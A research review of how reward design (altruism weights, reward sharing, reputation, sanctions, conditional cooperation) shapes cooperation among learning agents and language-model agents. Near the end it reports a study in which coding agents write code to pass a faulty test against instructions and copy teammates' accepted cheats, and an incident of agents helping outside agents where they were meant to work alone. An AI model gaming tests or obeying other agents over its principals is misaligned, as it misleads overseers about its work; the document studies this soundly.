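Contributing is better by 0.1 however many others contribute, and any s below 0.6 would also work. An altruism weight of 0.625 creates the same incentives, but in this design agents actually transfer rewards to one another, and each agent maximizes only its own reward after the transfers.

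Selfish agents still need a reason to sign the agreement. If four sign and share rewards among themselves, they gain by contributing and end with 2.4 each, while the outsider gets 3.4, more than the 3 it would get by joining. The agreement has to be void unless all five sign, so that refusing leaves everyone with 1. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that signing isn't always rational in some other games. In Chicken, for example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and a player who exploits a cooperator gets 4, so a player that is sure its partner will cooperate does worse by signing.

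The scheme also assumes a currency that all agents value equally and some means of enforcement, such as a legal contract or a program that makes the payments automatically. Somebody has to measure every agent's reward to divide it, which raises the privacy problem again.

Sharing rewards equally can make agents give away more than they need to. Suppose ten agents stand in a ring, and each can give up 1 unit of reward so that the next agent gains 3. For helping to be worthwhile, agents can keep at most a quarter of their rewards if they share the rest equally, but three-quarters if each shares only with the agent that helps it. Willis and colleagues' method for finding the best shares needs the payoffs for every combination of actions, however, and each extra agent roughly triples the computing time.

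Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested equal sharing with learning agents in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They first trained groups of selfish agents, then lowered the share of its own rewards that each agent kept, step by step, until returns stopped improving. From five runs per game, they estimated that seven agents could keep 25% to 29% of their rewards in Clean Up and 29% to 33% in an apple-harvesting world. In one Clean Up group, an agent came to clean full-time and received only its share of the rewards from apples the others picked.

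Returns were slightly lower with sharing in a third world, where five agents gather mushrooms. Some mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while others reward the whole group. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent did better in the long run by eating the kind that benefits everyone, although the situation looked like a dilemma. The designer of a sharing agreement can't always tell from the rules whether there is a dilemma to solve.

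### A reward built from public signals

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) introduces an added reward that needs neither private rewards nor an agreement. The agents decide when to run their owners' appliances. Electricity costs more when total demand is high, and each owner has a preferred starting time.

In the smallest example, two households want to run a 5-kilowatt appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. Together they push the price from $5 to $10 per kilowatt-hour, and each pays $500. If one waits ten hours, both pay $250 for electricity, but the inconvenience is equivalent to $300 more for the one that waits. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $800, yet the household that waits is worse off, at $550. Taking turns would bring each household's average down to $400 a day.

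An altruistic agent would have to know how much its neighbours dislike waiting. Perera and colleagues' agents use only total demand and the resulting prices. An agent receives a bonus if it has made a sacrifice, its own costs are below their recent average, and so are the costs of the others. The bonus is

Ω × (cost of cooperation) / (agent's total cost),

where Ω is a large constant. The cost of cooperation is the difference between what the agent paid and what it would have paid by responding selfishly to the others' demand. The household that waits pays $550 when it could have paid $500, so its cost of cooperation is $50.

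Over two days of taking turns, each household pays $800 in total. Perera and colleagues set Ω to 1,500 in their two-agent test and gave the agent's actual cost a weight of 0.01. With these settings, the agent in the example would learn almost entirely from the bonus, which would contribute about 93 to its learning signal, while the actual cost would contribute only 8.

An agent finds the others' demand by subtracting its own from the total, so with only two households it learns exactly when its neighbour uses electricity. The public signals also leave out inconvenience, so an agent can't tell whether its neighbours lowered their bills by giving up comfort.

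When six households in this market learned selfishly, their highest daily cost was more than double the highest cost under the best possible schedules. With the bonus, pairs of agents learned to take turns, and when each agent had two appliances, they found the best schedule more often than without it. Perera and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a simplified game in which the next day counts for about half as much as the current one. Most simulations without the bonus ended with both agents keeping to their preferred time, whereas agents with the bonus settled into taking turns, which lowered costs by about 25%.

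When only one household used the bonus, both still paid less than they would have without it. A household in this model therefore has a selfish reason to adopt the bonus even if its neighbour doesn't, although the neighbour gains more when the households give little weight to the future. The learning experiments with the bonus involved only two agents, and the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of appliances, so it is not yet clear whether the method would work for a whole street.

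## How each design holds up against selfish agents, errors and wrong settings

A designer who releases agents into a shared world can't choose the other agents in it. Suppose one of the five agents in the public goods game is selfish and keeps its unit, while the other four follow one of the designs.

If the other four agents are altruists with a weight above 1/2, they keep contributing whatever the selfish agent does. The selfish agent earns 3.4 by contributing nothing, and each altruist earns 2.4. The selfish agent would earn only 3 if it contributed, so it has no reason to change.

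Agents with a reputation reward also keep contributing alongside a free rider if the penalty for contributing less than average is large enough. The free rider lowers the group's average, so another agent that stops contributing falls less far below it. The penalty coefficient a therefore has to exceed about 0.73, compared with 0.5 without a free rider. The free rider has no such penalty in its reward and still earns 3.4.

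When four agents each fine the selfish agent, its payoff is 3.4 minus the four fines, so it earns more by contributing if each fine exceeds 0.1. The table repeats the calculation for groups with more than one selfish agent, with b, the penalty for contributing more than average, set to 0.18.

| Selfish agents | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each free rider, before fines | Penalty a that keeps the others contributing | Fine that makes the selfish agents contribute |
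|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.18 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.54 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | no amount | 0.40 |

Two altruists among three free riders still earn 1.2 each, more than the 1 they would get if nobody contributed. Only a lone altruist earns less than 1.

Altruism and reputation rewards affect only the agents whose rewards the designer sets. To change the incentives of anyone else's agent, other agents have to respond to what it does. They can fine it, or refuse to help it when it has a bad reputation. COOPER's partners gave it a reason to help them by refusing help in this way. Neither response works on an agent that can't learn or leaves too soon to be affected, and fining a persistent defector only adds to the punishers' losses.

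### Altruists among strangers

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) tested how trained agents cope with partners they have never met. They trained a group of agents in one of 21 simulated worlds, then replaced some of its members with unfamiliar agents called bots. The score was the average return of the tested agents, excluding the bots, and no agent learned during the test.

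The experiments used three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version that learns from the group's mean reward (w = 1). The table gives the range of average returns across the three algorithms.

| World | Company | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 16 trained together | 16.1–16.3 | 51.2–65.7 |
| Harvest | 14, with 2 greedy bots | 16.1–16.2 | 16.4–24.5 |
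| Harvest | 10, with 6 greedy bots | 15.9–16.7 | 5.5–13.4 |
| Clean Up | 7 trained together | 0.0 | 36.9–188.6 |
| Clean Up | 4, with 3 free riders | 0.0 | 3.5–28.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 trained together | 7.1–7.3 | 18.6–22.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6, with 2 defectors | 7.0–7.4 | 6.2–6.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, with 7 cooperators | 21.3–30.9 | 5.5–6.0 |

In Harvest, prosocial agents playing among themselves earned three to four times as much as selfish agents. Two greedy bots in a group of 16 removed most of that advantage, and six reversed it. The bots strip the patches the others leave to regrow. The agents could have driven the bots off with a beam, but agents trained only with other altruists have little reason to learn to defend a patch.

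Leibo and colleagues explain such results by saying that prosocial agents learn only to cooperate, so defectors can exploit them. This doesn't explain the last row of the table, where a prosocial agent among seven cooperators earned less than a third of what it earned among other altruists. Perhaps an agent trained on the group's mean has little reason to make sure it collects rewards itself. Its score also leaves out what it does for others, and on average across the worlds, the bots earned more when their visitors were prosocial.

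Clean Up is the main exception to the poor results, since selfish agents trained together earned nothing there. But the prosocial groups relied on particular members to do different jobs. In the most successful group, the average return fell from 188.6 to 13.5 when copies of a single agent filled all seven places. Losing a member whose job the others didn't do could therefore harm such a group even if no selfish agent joined it.

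*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) is a larger suite, with more than 50 worlds and 250 tests. Prosocial agents again did worse than selfish ones overall but better in Clean Up. They also did best in several other worlds, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Harvest. None of the agents learned to cooperate in the Coin Game, although altruistic training had worked there in other experiments. Agents that move at random do so badly in this game that every trained agent looks successful on the suite's relative scale. Agapiou and colleagues warn about this and describe their results as a rough guide, because they did not tune each method carefully.

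A public contest based on Melting Pot scored entries from 23 teams on 51 unseen tests. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model to estimate each entry's cooperative abilities from its scores and the demands of each test. The top entries were more likely to score highly where no cooperation was needed, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winning team had written rules by hand for particular worlds. Since the contest scored only what the tested agents earned for themselves, a high rank is weak evidence that an entry cooperates well.

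Guo and colleagues mixed selfish agents with agents trained on a common reward to measure the damage the selfish ones do. In the open version of Harvest, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns. It permanently emptied patches, while the cooperators held back even more than usual. Yet if all the others cooperated, the selfish agent would have earned more by cooperating too.

The layout of the world can limit this damage. When the apples grew in two separate rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to do severe harm, because an agent acting alone still had to find its way into the second room after emptying the first. In Clean Up, agents did benefit from free riding, provided that at least three others cleaned.

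### Sharing too little or too much

A badly chosen altruism weight can reduce a group's returns as much as a selfish intruder can. Guo and colleagues varied how much agents valued one another's rewards relative to their own, a ratio from 0 (selfish) to 1 (a common reward). In the five-player public goods game, any ratio above 1/6 makes contributing worthwhile. The best ratio varied widely across their simulated worlds. The table gives average collective returns for five of the nine.

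| World | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coin Game | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift game | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In the mining world, agents can dig iron alone or work together to dig more valuable gold, and a small concern for others is enough. In the gift game, tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away, and agents lose a lot of return with anything short of a common reward. In Clean Up, by contrast, a common reward produced little more than half the return of a ratio of 0.5. The return at 0.5 had a large standard deviation between runs, 340, but the difference between the two returns was more than twice that.

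For the Coin Game, a designer could have estimated where the change would come. An agent that takes its partner's coin gains 1 and makes the partner lose 2. If it leaves the coin and the partner collects it, the partner gains 1. Leaving the coin is better once the ratio exceeds 1/3, which fits the jump between 0.25 and 0.5. There is no such simple calculation for Clean Up, where the best ratio also depends on how well the agents learn which of their actions brought the reward.

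A moderate setting isn't always safe. When Guo and colleagues gave agents target angles, as McKee and colleagues had, groups in the open Harvest earned 80 at 0° (selfish), 68 at 45° and 255 at 90° (fully altruistic). In Clean Up, returns rose from 1,060 at 67.5° to 1,411 at 90°, but in McKee and colleagues' Clean Up, mixed groups averaging 75° had done best. However, Guo and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength at 90° and used it for every other angle, which favours full altruism.

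### Not knowing whether interests conflict

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, trained agents that couldn't be sure whether their public goods game was a dilemma. Ten agents played in random pairs with 4 coins each, and the multiplier on contributions ranged from 0.5 to 3.5. At multipliers below 1, contributing makes the pair poorer. Between 1 and 2 there is a dilemma, and above 2 even a selfish agent should contribute.

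Each agent saw the multiplier with a random error whose standard deviation was 2. An error this large makes a multiplier of 3.5 look smaller than 2 about 23% of the time.

Orzan and colleagues tested two remedies, a public label assigned by stern judging and a self-encounter reward. The self-encounter reward is an agent's payoff against a copy of itself, and it made up 90% of what the agents learned from. The table shows how often agents contributed. The last column shows the calculated rate for a selfish player that follows the best possible rule, which is to contribute whenever the multiplier it sees is above 2.

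| True multiplier | No error | Error | Error, with labels | Error, with self-encounter reward | Error, with both | Best selfish rule, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Errors made agents contribute far less, even where contributing was in their own interest. The agents were also too cautious, contributing only about half as often as a well-informed selfish player would have with the same errors. The remedies brought them close to what such a player would do, so much of the benefit may come from correcting poor learning rather than from making agents less selfish.

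Both remedies also made agents contribute more in the game with a multiplier of 0.5, where contributing is a mistake. With the self-encounter reward, the extra contributions lowered the average payoff by 0.44 coins per round in that game but raised it by 3.8 coins in the game with a multiplier of 3.5. The losses would outweigh the gains only if the first game were more than eight times as common as the second.

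A central observer set the labels using the true multiplier, which the agents did not know. It left all labels unchanged when the multiplier was below 1. An observer that made the same errors as the agents would sometimes give them bad labels for correctly refusing to contribute. The test therefore provides little evidence about how reputation would work if nobody knew the true multiplier.

Fixed agents that followed the label rule could make matters worse. When they made up 90% of the population, players contributed every time at a multiplier of 3.5 but also 45% of the time at 0.5, because errors often made the harmful game look worthwhile. The self-encounter reward reduced contributions at 0.5 from 45% to 13%, though this varied widely between runs.

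### Working for nothing

Agents can also change a selfish partner's incentives by giving it reward. With LIO, the method from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, each agent learns how much of its own reward to give others in response to their actions. To do this, it predicts how a gift will change the recipient's next learning step, and how the recipient's new behaviour will then affect the giver's reward.

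*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) found that an agent that pays for help, or one that is paid for it, can end up worse off than if it had never learned from payments. In a small game, one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point of reward, before the other can collect 1.1 points at a door. Ordinary selfish learners stayed where they were and earned 0. With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever and kept doing so after the other had stopped paying. The paying agent earns more if it can cut its payments without losing the other's help, and here the agent pulling the lever failed to react in time.

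Chelărescu then let agents refuse payments, which ended both the exploitation and the cooperation. This result may depend heavily on the chosen numbers. The worker needs at least 1 to cover its cost and the other agent can afford at most 1.1, so the range of fair prices is very narrow. The original game gives a reward of 10 at the door, which makes the range much wider. But selfish learners in that version both go straight to the door and lose 1, so an unpaid worker does no worse than they do, and Chelărescu's measure would not count it as exploited.

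In a two-player game of Clean Up with LIO, the cleaner ended with 100 and the agent that rewarded it ended with −60. Ordinary selfish learners earned 5 each, so LIO quadrupled the pair's total but left the rewarding agent 65 worse off. When that agent tried to give smaller rewards, the cleaner stopped cleaning.

### Whether altruistic rewards survive competition

A selfish agent that earns 3.4 while altruists earn 2.4 also threatens altruism in the long run, because altruistic reward settings may disappear if owners copy the settings of the agents that earn most.

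Whether altruism or selfishness spreads depends on how agents are grouped. Suppose half of a large population is altruistic and groups of five form at random. An altruist earns 1.8 on average and a selfish agent 2.2, so selfishness spreads. Now suppose agents tend to be grouped with their own type, so that half the groups have four altruists and one selfish agent, and the other half have one altruist and four selfish agents. A selfish agent still earns 1 more than each altruist in its group, but across the whole population altruists average 2.04 and selfish agents 1.96, so altruism spreads.

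Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of selection in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using the games Clean Up and Harvest. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, while a slower evolutionary process changed the small neural network that supplied each agent's added reward. When groups formed at random and each agent's own return decided which networks survived, evolution did not produce cooperation. Grouping agents with similar records of cooperation helped cooperation evolve.

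Cooperation also evolved in random groups when all the members shared one reward network and selection was based on the group's total return. A network that makes everyone contribute then competes with one that makes everyone free ride, and in the public goods game the first would win by 15 to 5. Altruistic rewards can therefore be expected to last if a company compares whole groups of its own agents, but not if separate owners each copy the most successful individual agent.

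### Cooperating only with cooperators

The obvious response to agents that exploit you is to stop cooperating with them. Tit-for-tat does this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by copying the partner's last move. In a simulated world, no single move counts as defection, so Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that works out how much its partner has gained by not cooperating.

1. Before the game, the agent learns two policies, a cooperative one by training on the sum of both players' rewards and a selfish one by training on its own.
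2. During the game, it starts with the cooperative policy. When the partner does something that policy would not do, the agent simulates how the game would continue after each of the two actions. The difference in the partner's reward is the partner's gain.
3. Once these gains add up to more than a set threshold, the agent switches to its selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. It then goes back to cooperating.

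The table shows the average score of the row player in the Coin Game.

| Player | Against a cooperator | Against a selfish agent | Against a conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Selfish agent | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| Conditional cooperator | 69 | −14 | 63 |

Two conditional cooperators do almost as well together as two unconditional cooperators, and a conditional cooperator loses far less to a selfish agent than an unconditional one does. It also gives its partner a reason to cooperate, since the partner earns 65 by cooperating and only 32 by being selfish. A selfish agent paired with an unconditional cooperator earns 109. When Lerer and Peysakhovich paired the conditional cooperator with a new selfish learner, the learner came to cooperate. They tried the same in a version of the video game Pong, but training was too unstable.

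The agent tolerates harmless differences in behavior because it measures gains instead of actions. A stricter agent that became permanently selfish after the first unexpected action scored only 2 against a copy of itself, no better than a pair of selfish agents. A high threshold prevents retaliation over small errors but also lets more of a partner's selfishness go unpunished.

For this protection, the agent needs two trained policies, an accurate simulator of the game and knowledge of its partner's rewards, and it has to run many simulations while it plays. Replacing the simulations with a learned estimate worked in the Coin Game, but less well and only after extra training. The method is also designed for two players.

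In a larger group, withdrawing cooperation hurts everyone. Suppose the four other agents in the public goods game respond to a free rider by keeping their own units for one round. The free rider gains 0.4 and then loses 2, so any selfish agent with a discount factor above 0.2 does better by contributing. But if the free rider never changes, the four agents alternate between earning 2.4 and 1, an average of 1.7 per round, when they could have earned 2.4 every round by continuing to contribute.

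Retaliation can also spread. In one of Leibo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tests, a visitor joined seven bots, each of which cooperated until partners had defected against it twice and from then on defected against everyone. A few defections soon led all the bots to defect against one another. Selfish visitors still earned more than prosocial ones (33 to 52, compared with 8 to 10), so this retaliation did not make selfishness unprofitable.

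### Comparisons on equal terms

Researchers have compared different amounts of altruism fairly well. Guo and colleagues compared selfish rewards, a common reward and several degrees of sharing in the same nine worlds, with the same basic learning algorithm. Both versions of Melting Pot tested selfish and fully altruistic agents with the same unfamiliar partners. Orzan and colleagues compared public labels with the self-encounter reward in one game with the same learners, but that reward doesn't include a share of any other agent's reward.

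Comparisons between altruism and punishment are less fair. In the same four worlds, Tang and colleagues ran CNM, their own punishment method, and a method that mixes agents' rewards. But CNM's failure in the Coin Game may be due to settings they did not report.

Each of the main designs has been tried in Clean Up, but the results can't fill the gap because the versions of the game differ. McKee and colleagues' agents could impose fines of 50, Vinitsky and colleagues' version has two kinds of pollution, and Leibo and colleagues' groups have seven members instead of five. A higher return in one version is therefore no evidence that its design is better. None of these experiments trains altruists, agents with a reputation reward and CNM agents in the same version, with equal tuning effort, and then exposes them to the same selfish partners.

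Melting Pot 2.0 contains some of the tests such a comparison would need. In one test, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve that plant green, and do best by accepting the local custom. An agent that learns what its group punishes should have an advantage there, but Agapiou and colleagues ran the test only with selfish and prosocial learners.

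## The same incentives applied to language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far began with random behaviour and learned everything from reward. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so it can play a public goods game sensibly the first time it is given the rules. Researchers study cooperation among such models in two ways. Some train a model further on a changed reward, which is reward shaping in the usual sense. Others place a finished model in a game that has reputation or sanctions, where it responds to incentives described in its prompt but its payoffs don't retrain it.

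Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied gossip in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* by giving already trained language models a public log for reporting how others had behaved. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) also studies gossip, but it starts with untrained networks, which exchange a single number with no agreed meaning and learn only from the payoffs of a donation game.

Wu and Silva's gossip agents also belong on the training side. They are Q-learners, not language models, and their reputation is part of their reward. In the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while agents without reputation consistently defected. In Harvest they collected more than 110 apples each, versus about 50 without reputation. Sharing opinions across the whole population brought the highest returns but the least equality, perhaps because every agent could then recognize one with a bad reputation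 and keep removing it from play.

### Training on a moral reward

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each. A lone defector got 4 and its partner got 0. The prompt gave these payoffs and both players' last moves, but called the choices "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't repeat what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma. The model played against either tit-for-tat or another learning model.

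The table lists the four rewards compared and how much more reward the model gets in a single round by cooperating than by defecting. ξ is the size of a penalty.

| Reward | What the model learns from | Gain if the partner last cooperated | Gain if the partner last defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Its own points | −1 | −1 |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | +2 | +2 |
| Deontological | −ξ for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | +ξ | 0 |
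| Game and deontological | Its own points, with the same penalty | ξ − 1 | −1 |

The utilitarian reward is twice the altruism formula with w = 1. It favours cooperating with everyone, including a partner that always defects and collects 4 points a round. The deontological reward gives the model no reason to prefer either action after a defection. When it is combined with the game's points and ξ is above 1, it favours tit-for-tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The combined reward therefore offers some protection against selfish partners, which the utilitarian reward lacks. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes this risk in language models, since ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may make a model easier to exploit.

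Tennant and colleagues found that the models learned the moral strategies. A model rewarded for its own points for half its training could also unlearn its selfish strategy when they switched it to a moral reward. Some of the strategies carried over to other matrix games. A language model can read the rules of a new game and may recognize a similar choice, whereas an ordinary learner trained on Clean Up could not apply what it had learned to the Coin Game. But matrix games are much alike, and in other settings a designer rarely has a table of everyone's payoffs to calculate a reward from.

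*MoralReason* (2025) tested transfer on written moral dilemmas instead. Training on a deontological reward raised a model's score for deontological decisions in unfamiliar dilemmas from 0.207 to 0.657. A utilitarian reward also worked, but a virtue-ethics reward had little effect, probably because the model already favoured virtue ethics. These results are weaker evidence about social dilemmas, because a model that reaches utilitarian verdicts about a written dilemma may still defect when cooperating would lose it points.

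### Rewarding one player for mutual cooperation

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained one model, called the shaper, to influence what another learns. They used the same small model and the same prisoner's dilemma. The shaper's partner updates after each episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updates only after five episodes, using its total reward from all of them, and its prompt includes a count of past outcomes. It can therefore learn that an action now will change its partner's behaviour later. Independent learners usually miss this connection, which is one reason they fail to learn to punish.

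With the ordinary payoffs, the shaper used its influence selfishly, earning 3.96 points per round while its partner earned 0.10. Garcia Segura and colleagues then raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and all five runs ended in mutual cooperation. The shaper averaged 5.88 points, including the bonus, and its partner averaged 2.86. Excluding the bonus, each earned about 3. Pairs of ordinary learners earned 1 each.

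Full altruism, where the shaper is rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs, moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. Against a defector, a shaper that learns from the sum gets 4 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it never has a reason to withhold cooperation. With the bonus for the joint outcome, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it still prefers to defect against a defector. That threat gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

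In a stag hunt, the shaper needed no change to its reward. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players hunted stags and earned 3.96 each.

### Finished models that can choose sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of an already trained model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gave the target one token or took away three.

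If all seven agents join the same group, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 tokens instead of contributing them. It loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, so moderate punishment is enough to deter free riding. But each agent again has an incentive to leave the punishing to others.

The table gives averages for each model. A free rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

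| Model | Tokens contributed | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
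| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average and gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. All the models used rewards more often than punishments.

Punishment lowered the groups' earnings. An agent earns 52 per round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if nobody contributes, as long as nobody punishes. A reward token only moves from one agent to another, but a punishment token reduces the group's total by 4. GPT-4o contributed least of the four ordinary models but earned the most, because it hardly ever punished. Based on its contributions alone, o3-mini at high effort should have earned about 47.5, but it earned 37.0, less than if no agent had contributed or punished. That result and the one for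 o1-preview each come from a single run.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring more cooperation and may undermine it. Zhu and colleagues explain this differently, arguing that reasoning models follow incentives more closely. In their donation game, no pair of agents meets twice, so a donor can benefit only through its reputation. They prove that if the game has a known last round, always refusing to donate is the only strategy that remains an equilibrium at every stage. If the game has no end, public gossip can sustain cooperation when γ is at least c/b, which is much the same condition as for public labels.

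The agents wrote about each donor in one of five tones, and the more negative messages warned that others might refuse to help that donor. This gossip consistently raised cooperation. Reasoning models cooperated when reputation made it worthwhile and refused when it didn't, while chat models often cooperated even when they had nothing to gain. Without gossip, for example, GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time, though DeepSeek-V3.1's chat version and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

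The two findings are compatible. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reshuffled the agents' identities every round, so no agent could build a reputation by contributing. A model that followed incentives closely therefore had little reason to contribute unless it expected sanctions. Their models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap between reasoning and ordinary models may not hold for current ones.

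### Voting on a norm

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses already-trained language models as villagers who fish a shared lake. Each villager chooses how hard to fish and has to eat a fixed amount to survive. Villagers see how hard others fished and how well they have done, and each can punish one other villager. They then propose rules for the community and vote on them. Nobody tells them how fishing affects the stock. The simulation ends when the fish run out, when a villager starves, or after 50 rounds.

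Some villagers were prompted with an altruistic instruction, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one. The instructions did not change any reward. When fish grew back slowly, the larger models survived longer with altruistic instructions, while the smaller ones failed early with either kind. When fish grew back quickly, smaller models with altruistic instructions sometimes caught too little and starved.

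Gupta and colleagues tested what helped villages last by removing the vote, the information about others' success, or both, using three of the models. Villages with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from successful neighbours lasted 17.6, and those that could only vote lasted 27.1. Among villages with selfish instructions, those that could only vote averaged 38.2 rounds, sometimes lasting longer than villages that could both vote and learn from neighbours. Copying a successful neighbour can be harmful because the villager with the most fish today may be overfishing the lake.

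The study provides less evidence about sanctions. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off only in simulations with simple rule-based agents, where the fish ran out sooner without it. They also list the cost of punishing as zero, which would remove the second-order free-rider problem.

### Copying what the group accepts

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied imitation in a setting closer to real work. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a single model session. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. It could submit honest code or report the faulty test, but its instructions forbade it to write code just to pass that test.

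Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of the agents that saw a shared record showing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. The agents were no longer being trained, and nobody rewarded them for agreeing with their teammates.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate for the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

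Vaid suggests two reasons why the cheats spread. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which fits the strong effect of the label. They can also learn from the record how to pass a test that no honest program can pass, which would explain why rejected cheats spread too.

Both explanations count against rewarding conformity. Suppose a designer trained these models as CNM agents and counted a passed test as approval. Their classifiers would learn that the group approves of the cheat, and an agent that punished it would lose reward. CNM groups can already settle on arbitrary norms, and here a faulty test would determine the norm. The reward would also discourage agents from objecting, even though objections can reduce cheating. When the cheat had no label, a warning from one honest agent reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated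 despite a warning. The predictions about CNM training are extrapolations, since Vaid did not train any models.

The public record that CNM relies on creates a further problem, because the examples of punished behaviour that a classifier needs can also show a language model how to cheat. One remedy would be to keep the verdict and delete the cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading.

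Models differ greatly in how easily they follow a bad example. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, so the percentages above describe that model better than they describe language models in general.

### Helping outside the intended group

Rewarding agents for their group's success may also lead them to help one another where the designer wants them to work separately. OpenAI believes that collaboration among its agents outside the intended setting began as a generalization from multi-agent training (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

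A forum author hypothesizes the link to shared reward, reasoning that if agents learned from the sum of their group's scores, training would have taught them to give up their own score whenever this raised the total. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving a hard task worth 1 point. If one gives up its task to help the others and raises their chances to 30%, the expected total rises from 1.0 to 1.2. An agent that learns only from its own score loses 0.2 by helping, while one that learns from the total gains 0.2. The agent that learned from the total may go on helping after training, even when scores are no longer shared.

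Agents might help strangers who ask because they were trained on a shared reward, or because they learned to carry out requests from a coordinating agent, regardless of how they were rewarded. A designer could distinguish between these explanations by training copies of one model on the same group tasks, rewarding some for their own scores and others for the group's total, and then counting how often each kind helps others when it is supposed to work alone.
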